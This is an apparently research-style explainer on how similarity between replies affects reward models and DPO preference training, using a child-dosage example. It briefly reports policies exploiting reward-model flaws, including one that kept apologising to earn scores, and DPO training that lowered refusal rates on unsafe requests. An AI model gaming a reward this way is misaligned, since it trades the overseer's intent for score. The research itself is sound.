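$T$ gives the actual probabilities of what follows an action $a$ in a situation $s$, and $\tilde T$ gives the probabilities the person believes. $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The fraction is 90 times the largest reward when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 times when $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding could cause a large loss in a long task. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, not its typical size.

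*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) concludes that people and machines have to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The maze experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because ignoring the player's concepts caused a serious error in one kind of case and little harm in the others. The successful program's designers had also told it which feature of the maze a player might overlook, and a reward model usually lacks that kind of information.

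### What if training changes the similarities?

These results may not carry over to RLHF, mainly because training on preference pairs can change how similar a reward model treats two replies as being. For example, training could make the model treat replies that give different doses as less similar.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what one training step does to the score of a reply that isn't in the training data. They assumed that the reward model computes its score with a linear layer and that its hidden representations stay fixed. The change in score is then

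$$\Delta r(\text{new})=\eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\big\rangle$$

where each $h$ is a reply's hidden representation, $\eta$ is the step size, and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is cosine similarity before dividing by the lengths. A new reply gains if its representation is more aligned with the chosen reply than with the rejected one.

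In the toy embedding of topic and dose, the safe 0.5 mg reply is (10, 0.5) and the dangerous 5 mg reply is (10, 5). Suppose the overseer prefers the 0.5 mg reply to an off-topic one at (2, 0). The difference between chosen and rejected is (8, 0.5), so the label raises the 0.5 mg reply by 80.25 units and the 5 mg reply by slightly more, 82.5. If the overseer instead compares the two doses directly, the difference is (0, −4.5). The 0.5 mg reply then loses 2.25 units and the 5 mg reply loses 22.5, which shifts the gap between them by about 20 units in favor of the safe reply. Even with fixed representations, the effect of a mismatch depends on which pairs the overseer sees.

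Razin and colleagues then trained real reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, updating all the weights, and the results still matched the predictions. In one test, the preferred replies agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed with it. Ordinary reward models ranked reworded versions of these replies perfectly, while implicit reward models, the kind that DPO trains, ranked only about 2% of the reworded pairs correctly. Implicit models' scores depend more on the exact words, so training on a preferred reply can lower the score of a paraphrase. These models also did worse on paraphrased and translated replies from a large general dataset, but about as well as ordinary reward models, or better, when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This suggests that a label in DPO may carry over more easily from the 0.5 mg reply to the 5 mg reply, which shares nearly all its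 words, than to a safe paraphrase.

A larger experiment shows that a model's existing similarities also help predict how training on one value affects others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained four language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on each of 49 values separately, once with DPO and once by imitation of good examples. After each run, they tested the model on 66 values to see which others had risen or fallen along with the trained one.

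Before training, they had measured how similar the values were in two ways. One compared embeddings of the values' written descriptions, and the other used the model's internal activations on examples of replies that followed or violated each value. Similarity between the descriptions barely predicted how training would spread, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45, out of a maximum of about 0.89 for any measure of this type.

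The result doesn't directly show a mismatch with people, because a separate embedding model, rather than a person, compared the descriptions of the values. The models studied were also language models rather than reward models. But a developer might read a list of values and guess that training on "honesty" will also improve whatever sounds like honesty, which is close to the method that failed. Switching to another base model may not help much, because the similarities between values inside one model correlated with those inside another at 0.84 on average.

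In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the base language model survives in a reward model. They had each reward model score every word in the model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships. The base models showed the same difference before any preference training.

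They then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The difference was widest early in training and then narrowed. With 77,000 preference pairs, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. About 100,000 pairs from another dataset removed most of it. But reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from other researchers showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Those researchers used a method designed to preserve the base model's hidden states, which may be why the gap lasted, though the comparison wasn't controlled.

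This is indirect evidence about similarity. Christian and colleagues measured which words the models score highly, and a reward model could inherit a tendency to score "freedom" highly without inheriting a way of judging which replies are alike. Still, the narrowing suggests that preference training can override what a model starts with, given enough relevant pairs. As a smaller sign of inheritance, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, reports that they slightly favour replies written by their own base model, whatever preference data they were trained on.

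Training can also change representations in ways the overseer never asked for. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took two reward models that had already learned from 26 million preference pairs and trained them further on only 1,000. In one version, both replies in each pair gave sound medical advice, and the politer one was labeled as better. They then measured the angle between the model's representations of sound and harmful advice, at the point in the network where it computes the score. In the Llama-based model, training on politeness reduced this angle from just under 30 degrees to about 4, which made the two representations almost the same.

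The model still preferred sound advice in about 90% of test pairs, down from 100%, because the scoring layer could use the small difference that remained. But it scored sound advice only 3 points higher on average, down from 37. When Puri and Prakash instead labelled harmful advice as better in medicine or finance alone, the Llama-based model came to prefer harmful advice in 88% to 98% of pairs across eight subjects, including law and home safety. Language models trained by DPO on the same harmful pairs reversed their preferences less often, and their representations of sound and harmful advice moved further apart.

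Reward models can reshape their similarities, but not necessarily towards the overseer's. The politeness labels did not train the model to keep sound advice separate from harmful advice, and a developer who wants to protect a distinction like this would probably have to keep including pairs that depend on it.

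## What happens when only one side sees a difference between two answers?

A preference pair teaches a model what the overseer wants only if both of them register the difference that the label depends on. An overseer sees a difference if it would affect which answer they prefer. In this section, a model "sees" a difference if its representations of the two answers are far enough apart to give them clearly different scores. There are four possible cases:

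| | The model separates the answers | The model barely separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer sees a difference | The label can teach the distinction | The model loses the distinction, or training has side effects |
| The overseer sees none | The label is noise that the model can fit | The label has little to teach but can still have side effects |

### Labels on answers the overseer can't tell apart

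*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two odd pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset in which GPT-4 rather than a person picked the better answer. In one pair, both answers are the single word "Female." In the other, GPT-4 preferred "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" to "Dan got coke out of the cooler."

The identical pair does no harm because identical texts always get identical scores. The pair adds 0.69 to the loss whatever the model's weights are, so training on it doesn't change them. The pair about Dan is riskier because a model can easily tell the two sentences apart. If the label reflects no real preference, the model may still learn to favour longer answers, or answers that explain who someone is.

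A reward model can learn to favor an irrelevant feature by chance. Suppose overseers label 100 pairs by tossing a coin, and exactly one answer in each pair has some irrelevant feature, such as a bulleted list. The chance that the preferred answer has the feature in 60 or more of the pairs is about 2.8%. If 1,000 features vary independently in this way, about 28 of them will appear in the preferred answer at least 60 times. To fit a 60–40 split, a reward model scores answers with the feature higher by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.405. Under the penalty described earlier, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of an answer with the feature over an equally good one without it by $e^{0.405/\beta}$, which is about 58 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

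If overseers who see no difference between two answers choose at random, more labels reduce the resulting error. With 10,000 pairs, a 60–40 split would almost never arise by chance. But if those overseers share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, the model learns that habit more reliably with more labels.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model trained against it kept apologizing to earn those scores until the training collapsed. The paper doesn't trace the error to pairs that overseers couldn't tell apart, but labels on such pairs could produce the same result.

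Letting overseers mark ties would remove many of these accidental lessons. But a tie also pulls the two answers' scores together when the overseer has missed a difference, such as a decimal point.

### Near-duplicates that count as separate answers

The number of versions of an answer in the data can also distort a reward model. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines approximate clones as two answers that are very close under a chosen distance measure and that every overseer values almost equally, such as a reply and a copy with one adjective replaced by a synonym. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that such clones are common because a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas, each of which can be worded in many ways.

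An overseer has no reason to prefer one clone to another, but standard reward fitting treats clones as separate alternatives. If every answer has its own score and the data contain enough comparisons of every pair, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate, the chance that a random overseer prefers the answer to a random answer from the data. Ranking answers this way closely resembles the Borda count, a voting rule known to be sensitive to duplicate candidates.

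Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which 40% of overseers rank three answers a > b > c, 30% rank them c > a > b, and 30% rank them b > c > a. The overseers' choices are slightly noisy. The table gives each answer's win rates, counting a comparison with itself as 0.50.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average | Average after adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
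| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Adding a copy of c moves first place from a to b, although no overseer has changed their mind. Overseers usually prefer b to c and c to a, so comparing both answers with a second copy of c raises b's score relative to a's. The effect depends on disagreement between overseers. If they all shared the same underlying scores, the fit would recover those scores almost regardless of how many copies of each answer were in the data.

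To repair this, Procaccia and colleagues give each answer a weight $w$ equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They then fit the scores by minimising

$$-\sum_{x_1,x_2} w(x_1)\,w(x_2)\,P(x_1\succ x_2)\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x_1)-r(x_2))}}$$

plus a small penalty on large scores. Here $P(x_1\succ x_2)$ is the share of the time that overseers prefer $x_1$ to $x_2$. A clone takes most of its weight from the answer it resembles. For example, if three answers lie at three corners of a square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth answer appears close to one of the answers with weight 0.375, the two together have a weight of 0.42, and the others fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the voting example, if c and its copy each get half of c's old weight, the averages return to 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, and a is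 first again.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of overseer, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, answers about romance had the highest average score before the researchers added clones, and answers about art had the highest afterwards. With the weights, adding clones barely changed the averages. The test used one prompt and no human overseers, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice.

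### If the distance puts 0.5 mg beside 5 mg

The repair depends on how the distance between answers is measured. Halpern and colleagues point out that a developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when two answers count as close. Procaccia and colleagues suggest the distance between embeddings as a reasonable choice for text, but some embeddings may place the two dosage replies very close together.

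None of these researchers tested that case, so its consequences can only be inferred from how the method works. Suppose the data contain the two dosage replies and two quite different replies to the same question. If the method treats the dosage replies as clones of one answer, each might get a weight of 1/6, while the other two get 1/3 each. The comparison between the two doses would count only a quarter as much as the comparison between the other two replies, though it may be the only label that depends on the decimal point.

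If each reply had its own freely adjustable score, the fit could still rank the doses correctly. But the network in the Paris test computes scores from the embeddings, so it would be hard to separate two replies with nearly the same embedding. Robustness to clones, as Procaccia and colleagues define it, even requires sufficiently close answers to have nearly equal scores, which is desirable when the answers differ only by a synonym but dangerous when one gives ten times the dose of the other.

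Their proof rules out such cases by assuming that the difference between an overseer's scores for two answers is at most some constant $K$ times the distance between the answers. If the dosage replies are 0.01 apart and a doctor's scores for them differ by 10, $K$ must be at least 1,000, and the guarantee becomes useful only for answers much closer together than these. If the embedding puts both replies at the same point, the assumption fails.

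### Distinctions the model loses

When only the overseer sees a difference, the model can't score the two answers differently, however clear the label is. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure the cost of this. They start from the excess loss, which is how much worse a reward model predicts overseers' choices than a predictor that knows exactly what share of overseers prefers each answer. They show that it splits into two parts:

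$$\text{excess loss}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

For any pair of answers, $\bar p$ is the share of overseers who prefer the first, and $\hat p$ is the share that the reward model predicts from its scores. The intermediate quantity $\tilde p$ is the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that the embedding represents identically. The embedding loss measures the information lost when the embedding merges answers that overseers distinguish. The agreement cost measures how far the averaged preferences are from fitting any single set of scores.

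Suppose 99% of doctors prefer the 0.5 mg reply to the 5 mg reply, but the embedding puts both at the same point. The reward model then has to predict 50%, which gives an embedding loss of 0.64 on this pair, close to the maximum of 0.69 for a preference that everyone shares. If the embedding separated the doses, the scoring layer could predict 99%, and the embedding loss would be zero.

In this formula, an embedding either merges two answers completely or keeps them distinct. Real networks seldom give two different texts exactly the same representation, so a network might have almost no embedding loss by this definition and still represent the doses almost identically. A scoring layer could in principle magnify a tiny difference, but it must use the same weights for every answer.

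Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with fixed features and a linear scoring layer can rank two answers in the opposite order from every overseer. Training has to find one set of weights for all the comparisons. If two answers that the overseers rank unanimously differ mainly along a feature direction that has little influence on the total loss, the weights that suit the other comparisons can reverse their order.

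A January 2026 study by Huang and colleagues gives some evidence on how closely similarity and reward are related in current models. They took 100 preferred and 100 rejected answers from UltraFeedback, each with its prompt, and computed their representations in Llama 3 8B. Two preferred answers, or two rejected ones, were on average more similar than one of each, and the gap grew in the deeper layers. The researchers then sampled 300 pairs and scored the answers with a separate reward model built on the closely related Llama 3.1. Answers that were more similar in one of Llama's deep layers tended to have closer scores.

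Huang and colleagues' result fits the worry that a model gives similar scores to answers it represents as similar, but doesn't establish that this happens. They sampled the preferred and rejected answers separately, so most pairs combined answers to different prompts. Preference training compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores for different prompts relate. They also didn't ask people how similar the answers were, so some pairs with similar representations and scores may also have seemed alike to an overseer.

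Huang and colleagues also observed that reward models often gave nearly identical scores to several answers to the same prompt, especially late in training, when the answers had become more alike. To spread the scores out, they added a term to the reward model's loss and trained the model on pairs made from the answers it had scored highest and lowest, without new labels from an overseer. This could widen differences that don't matter to the overseer as easily as ones that do.

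Sometimes the language model represents a difference that people recognize but the reward model's scores fail to penalize. Huang and colleagues sorted answers by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited flaws in the reward model. In Llama's representations, the average similarity was 0.75 among the normal answers and 0.67 among the exploitative ones, but only 0.45 between the groups. Their method, which feeds these representations into the reward model, raised the trained models' win rates on a standard test of chat answers by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points.

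### Why finer distinctions are not always better

Dong and colleagues argue that using a more detailed embedding to fix errors caused by merged answers can create a new difficulty, because each newly separated pair of answers is another comparison that a single set of scores has to fit.

Their example has three answers. Two thirds of overseers prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. This cycle arises if three equally large groups rank the answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, so it can occur even when no overseer is confused.

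No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority requires a score lead of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The first answer would have to lead the second by that much, the second the third, and the third the first. These leads would add up to about 2.08, but the score differences around any cycle must sum to 0.

Suppose each answer has two yes-or-no features: (1, 0) for the first answer, (0, 1) for the second and (1, 1) for the third. An embedding that keeps only the first feature merges the first and third answers. Their comparisons with the second answer average to 50%, so the cycle is lost in the model's representation. An embedding that keeps both features separates all three answers and preserves the cycle.

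| Embedding | Embedding loss per pair | Agreement cost per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

By the formula, the extra feature makes no difference here, because the best a reward model can do with either embedding is to give all three answers the same score. By comparison, separating the dosage replies saves 0.64, because nearly all the doctors agree about them.

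Dong and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated overseers and on three real datasets, Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot conversations). They represented the items with small, ready-made text embeddings and varied the number of dimensions. In each case, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as dimensions were added. On the simulated data, Jester and Sushi, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. For MT-Bench, the dataset closest to ordinary preference training, they say only that the total "may be minimized" at an intermediate number.

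The rise in agreement cost is well supported, but an upturn in the total needs another explanation. If a larger embedding only adds distinctions, the scoring layer can always give the newly separated answers the same score as before, so the lowest achievable total can't increase. The paper's theorem shows that lower bounds on the two parts move in opposite directions, which doesn't establish that the total rises. The upturn might come from how the researchers fitted the scores, for example if gradient descent stopped before it reached the best ones.

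Finer distinctions can still cause harm. With limited labels, every extra feature is another chance to fit noise, as in the coin-toss example. When overseers' preferences form a cycle, incidental details such as the number of copies of each answer can decide which one scores highest. Training the embedding and the scores together doesn't guarantee a good compromise. In a simulation by Dong and colleagues, ten rounds of fitting scores and shifting the data towards high-scoring answers increased the total loss.

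A developer therefore needs an embedding that separates the answers overseers consistently distinguish, and adding dimensions doesn't ensure that.

### When training lowers the preferred answer

Training on a pair of similar answers with direct preference optimization (DPO) can make both less likely, which is worse than failing to teach the difference between them. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log probabilities, each measured relative to the starting model, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rejected one's from 0.1 to 0.01. The loss falls because the preferred answer goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely. But the total probability of all other answers rises from 0.7 to 0.89, even though the overseer gave no feedback on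 them.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", but the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning. The researchers trained small and medium-sized models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that gained included "No" and "Never".

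The explanation lies in how a language model chooses words. Each word $z$ has a list of numbers $W_z$, its unembedding, and the word becomes more likely the better this list lines up with the model's hidden representation of the text so far. Training on a one-word pair moves the hidden representation in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's. For any third word, the change in log probability is, up to an amount that is the same for all words, proportional to

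$$\langle W_z,\;W_{\text{preferred}}-W_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$$

A toy example shows why "Yes" can win. Suppose the first number in each list runs from denial to agreement, so that "Never" is (−3, 1), "No" is (−2, 1), "Maybe" is (0, 1) and "Yes" is (3, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), whose inner product with "Yes" is 3 and with "Maybe" is 0. The overseer wanted a milder refusal, but the subtraction removes what "No" and "Never" share and leaves only a step towards agreement.

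For longer answers, the hidden representations of the two answers also matter. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that indicates which pairs are risky, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_{\text{preferred}},\,H_{\text{rejected}}\rangle-\|H_{\text{preferred}}\|^2$$

Each $H$ is the sum of the model's hidden representations over all the positions in an answer. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. Suppose the toy embeddings of topic and dose stand in for these sums. Preferring the 0.5 mg reply at (10, 0.5) to the 5 mg reply at (10, 5) then gives a score of 102.5 − 100.25 = 2.25, while preferring it to an off-topic reply at (2, 0) gives 20 − 100.25 = −80.25. The dosage pair carries the greater risk of lowering the preferred answer's probability, but it is also the pair from which the model could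 learn about the decimal point.

Unlike ordinary similarity, the score changes when the two answers are swapped. If the 5 mg reply were preferred, the score would be −22.5. In real data, pairs with a long rejected answer and a short preferred one tend to score high.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues divided preference data into groups of 512 pairs by CHES score and trained a model on each group separately. Training raised the log probability of the preferred answers in groups with low scores, but lowered it increasingly as scores rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the inner product of the answers' final hidden representations, did not predict the effect. An overseer who reads two answers and finds them alike therefore can't reliably tell whether training on the pair will make the preferred answer less likely.

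### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then showed that the effect can undo safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance, and when both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. Training on these pairs with DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B.

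For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The labels on these pairs carried little information about safety, and breaking the ties at random gave similar results. The difference between two refusals is unimportant to both the judge and the model, but training still has to push them apart. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs in which both answers complied.

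Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Adding a term to the loss that rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, so some of the benefit may come from removing pairs that a developer could have recognized without the score.

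### Should developers discard similar pairs?

Later papers agree that displacement is common in DPO but differ on its cause and the best remedy. In a test on Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues found that for 71.4% of pairs, a training step that lowered the rejected answer's probability would also tend to lower the preferred answer's. They multiply the rejected answer's reward by a number slightly below 1, so that training lowers that answer's probability less strongly. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raises the preferred answer's probability but narrows its margin over the rejected answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the measure that keeps the model near its starting point.

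Other explanations of displacement involve answers outside the pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a training step on one pair also raises the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one. With many pairs, these effects can interfere and lower the probability of some preferred answers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO's unnormalized implicit rewards, which leave it unable to account fully for answers outside the data. Pairs of similar answers could still contribute under these explanations, but the explanations suggest that removing such pairs may not be enough to prevent displacement.

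Discarding every pair that the model represents as similar would remove the paired refusals, but it would also remove the dosage replies and what the model could learn from them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against the usual practice of filtering out difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, trains on pairs in order of difficulty, and it outperformed CHES filtering and two changes to the loss when used to train Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. That result concerns general answer quality, so it doesn't show whether the method would preserve a rare but important distinction, such as a difference in dose.

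A developer can't decide whether to drop a pair from its CHES score alone, because a high score may mean that the answers are equally good or that the model's representations don't capture the difference between them. The overseer's judgment distinguishes the two cases. If the overseer considers two refusals interchangeable, the developer loses little by dropping the pair. But if a doctor says that two replies with a high score are very different, the developer could keep the pair and use a training method that keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling.

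## What if a preference is itself a judgment of distance?

So far, similarity has mattered because it determines how far a preference label spreads. In the ideal point model, which Clyde Coombs introduced to psychology in 1950, the preference itself depends on similarity, because a person prefers whichever item is closer to an imagined best one. A preference pair then becomes an anchored triplet question, "Is reply A or reply B closer to my ideal?" *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) treats preferences this way, with the person's ideal in place of the usual third item. The learner has to infer the ideal from the answers, so if its measure of distance is wrong, its estimate of what the person wants can be wrong too.

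### An ideal point and the wrong distance

Suppose two numbers describe each reply about a child's medicine. The first runs from too terse (negative) to too wordy (positive), and the second from too low a dose to too high a dose. The doctor's ideal reply is at (0, 0). A Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance after a matrix $M$ has reweighted and mixed the features:

$$\|x-u\|_M^2=(x-u)^\top M\,(x-u)$$

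Here $x$ is an item and $u$ is the ideal point. If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is ordinary squared distance. The numbers on the diagonal of $M$ set how much each feature counts, much like Nosofsky's attention weights. Suppose the doctor's $M$ has 1 and 9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that dose counts nine times as much as wording.

| Reply | Position | Ordinary squared distance from ideal | Doctor's squared distance from ideal |
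|---|---|---|---|
| Too wordy, right dose | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Well worded, dose slightly high | (0, 1) | 1 | 9 |

The doctor prefers the wordy reply, although the one with the slightly high dose is nearer to the ideal by ordinary distance. A learner that assumes ordinary distance can explain this choice only by moving the ideal. Suppose the doctor also prefers a reply at (−2, 0), which is too terse but has the right dose, to the high-dose reply. Under ordinary distance, both choices fit only if the learner places the ideal more than 1.5 units below the right dose. The learner might settle on (0, −2), which is at a squared distance of 8 from both right-dose replies and 9 from the high-dose one. It would then aim for a badly underdosed reply, which by the doctor's own measure is at a squared distance of 36 from the true ideal.

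Further answers can reveal the error. If the doctor also prefers both right-dose replies to one with a slightly low dose, at (0, −1), the same reasoning puts the ideal dose more than 1.5 units too high. No ideal point fits all four answers under ordinary distance, so the learner would have to treat some of the doctor's consistent choices as noise.

The numbers off the diagonal of $M$ let one feature compensate for another. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) gives the example of a shopper whose favourite shoe material depends on the price. In medicine, a larger dose may be fine if the patient takes it less often. Suppose the two features are now dose and frequency, each with weight 1, and the off-diagonal numbers are 0.8. A reply that is one unit too high on both has a squared distance of 3.6, while one that is one unit too high on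 dose and one unit too low on frequency has a squared distance of 0.4. The ordinary squared distance is 2 for both.

### Learning the distance from preferences

Xu and Davenport showed that a learner can infer $M$ and the ideal point together, from preferences alone. The difference between two items' squared distances from the ideal is

$$\|x_i-u\|_M^2-\|x_j-u\|_M^2=x_i^\top Mx_i-x_j^\top Mx_j-2(x_i-x_j)^\top Mu$$

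The term $u^\top Mu$ appears in both squared distances and cancels. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) then replaces $-2Mu$ with a single unknown vector $v$. This makes the expression linear in the unknowns, so they are much easier to find. If the expression is negative, the person prefers item $i$.

The doctor's four answers show how this works. Let $a$ be the unknown weight on wording and $b$ the unknown weight on dose. The preference for (2, 0) over (0, 1) gives

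$$4a-b+2v_1-v_2<0$$

The other three answers give the same inequality with different signs on $v_1$ and $v_2$. Adding all four inequalities cancels $v$ and leaves $b>4a$. So the answers show, without any questions about similarity, that dose counts more than four times as much as wording. They can't determine the overall scale of $M$, because doubling every squared distance changes no preference.

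In simulations with two features and 100 items, Xu and Davenport's method recovered the ideal point and the ranking of items more accurately than two methods that assumed ordinary distance. When ordinary distance was correct, their method lost very little accuracy.

They also tried it on applications to a PhD program at Georgia Tech, using 3,333 comparisons among 100 applicants. The learned $M$ gave the most weight to combinations of grades and writing scores and to recommendation letters, as the researchers had expected. But the learned ideal applicant scored only about 162 out of 170 on the quantitative test, although a higher score should never count against anyone. Xu and Davenport explain that the admissions committee considered many things the five features left out, and that some rejected applicants had higher test scores than some who won fellowships. Fitting those decisions with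 only the five features moved the ideal. A chatbot's overseer could cause a similar error by judging replies on something the embedding barely represents.

### How many comparisons does this take?

With $d$ features, $M$ contains $d(d+1)/2$ separate numbers, because it is symmetric, and the ideal point contains another $d$. One person therefore has to supply at least

$$\frac{d(d+1)}{2}+d$$

answers. That is 5 for two features but 501,500 for an embedding with 1,000 dimensions.

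Canal and colleagues reduce the number of answers each person must give by assuming that many people share one $M$ and differ only in their ideal points. Each of $K$ people then supplies $d$ answers for their own ideal point and an equal share of the answers needed to learn $M$.

| People sharing $M$ | Answers per person, 100 dimensions | Answers per person, 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,150 | 501,500 |
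| 100 | 150.5 | 6,005 |
| 10,000 | 100.5 | 1,050 |

These minimums assume that each answer gives the exact difference between two squared distances. A real preference label gives only the sign of that difference, so a learner would need more labels, though the number required by Canal and colleagues' guarantees grows in roughly the same way. Sharing doesn't reduce the number of different items required, which is still over half a million for 1,000 dimensions.

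Sharing also can't reduce the number of answers needed from each person to $d$ or below. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that if each person makes at most $d$ comparisons, even answers from infinitely many people generally reveal nothing about $M$. For any $M$ the learner guesses, each person's answers give at most $d$ linear equations for the $d$ unknown numbers in $v$. If those equations are independent, some ideal point solves them. This is why the learner in the example could explain the doctor's first two answers with ordinary distance and a misplaced ideal, and needed more answers to discover the mistake.

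The exception is when the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways. Suppose replies have three features: dose, frequency and wording. Some people compare replies that differ only in dose and frequency, others compare replies that differ only in dose and wording, and the rest compare replies that differ only in frequency and wording. The learner can estimate one part of $M$ from each set of comparisons, with fewer answers per person, and the three parts together contain all six numbers. If the replies in each set varied in only one feature, the learner would get the weights but not how the features compensate for one another. Wang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data only. When each overseer has time for only a handful of comparisons, a developer could collect sets of replies that differ in a few known ways, such as dose and wording.

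### Is it the same distance as in similarity judgments?

Canal and colleagues' test on real people suggests that a preference may not be a judgment of distance. They used the colour preferences of 48 people, who had each compared every pair of 37 colours. Three numbers represented each colour: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Colour scientists designed the space defined by these numbers so that equal distances would look like equal differences. If people judged colours by their distance from a favourite in this space, ordinary distance should have predicted their preferences well.

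It predicted them much worse than a learned $M$, which gave most of the weight to lightness. People can apparently see a difference in hue as clearly as a difference in lightness and still care less about it when choosing a favourite. A developer who asks overseers how alike two replies look may therefore not learn the distance their preferences depend on.

### Rewarding similarity to preferred examples

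A developer can build an ideal point from examples that people preferred, instead of inferring it from comparisons, and reward a system for being similar to it. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) describes a method called SARA that does this for simulated robots. The examples are recordings of a robot's states and actions, called trajectories.

SARA first sorts the trajectories from all preference pairs into a preferred set and a rejected set. If the overseer marked a tie, both trajectories go into both sets. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers. SARA then randomly divides each set into two subsets, and a second network turns each subset into a single vector. Training pulls the two preferred vectors together and the two rejected vectors together, and pushes the preferred vectors away from the rejected ones. The subsets change on every pass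 through the data, so the networks have to learn what preferred trajectories generally have in common.

After training, the whole preferred set goes through the networks to produce one fixed vector, $z_p^*$. The reward at time $t$ is the cosine similarity between this vector and $z_t$, the representation of what the robot has done so far:

$$r_t=\cos(z_t,\,z_p^*)$$

The vector $z_p^*$ acts as an ideal point, and the trained networks do the work of $M$.

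Rajaram and colleagues designed SARA to tolerate wrong labels. They reversed some of the labels in datasets of 100 to 500 pairs, then trained robots on the resulting rewards. The table compares the scores (higher is better) of SARA and Preference Transformer, a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula, on one hopping task and one kitchen task.

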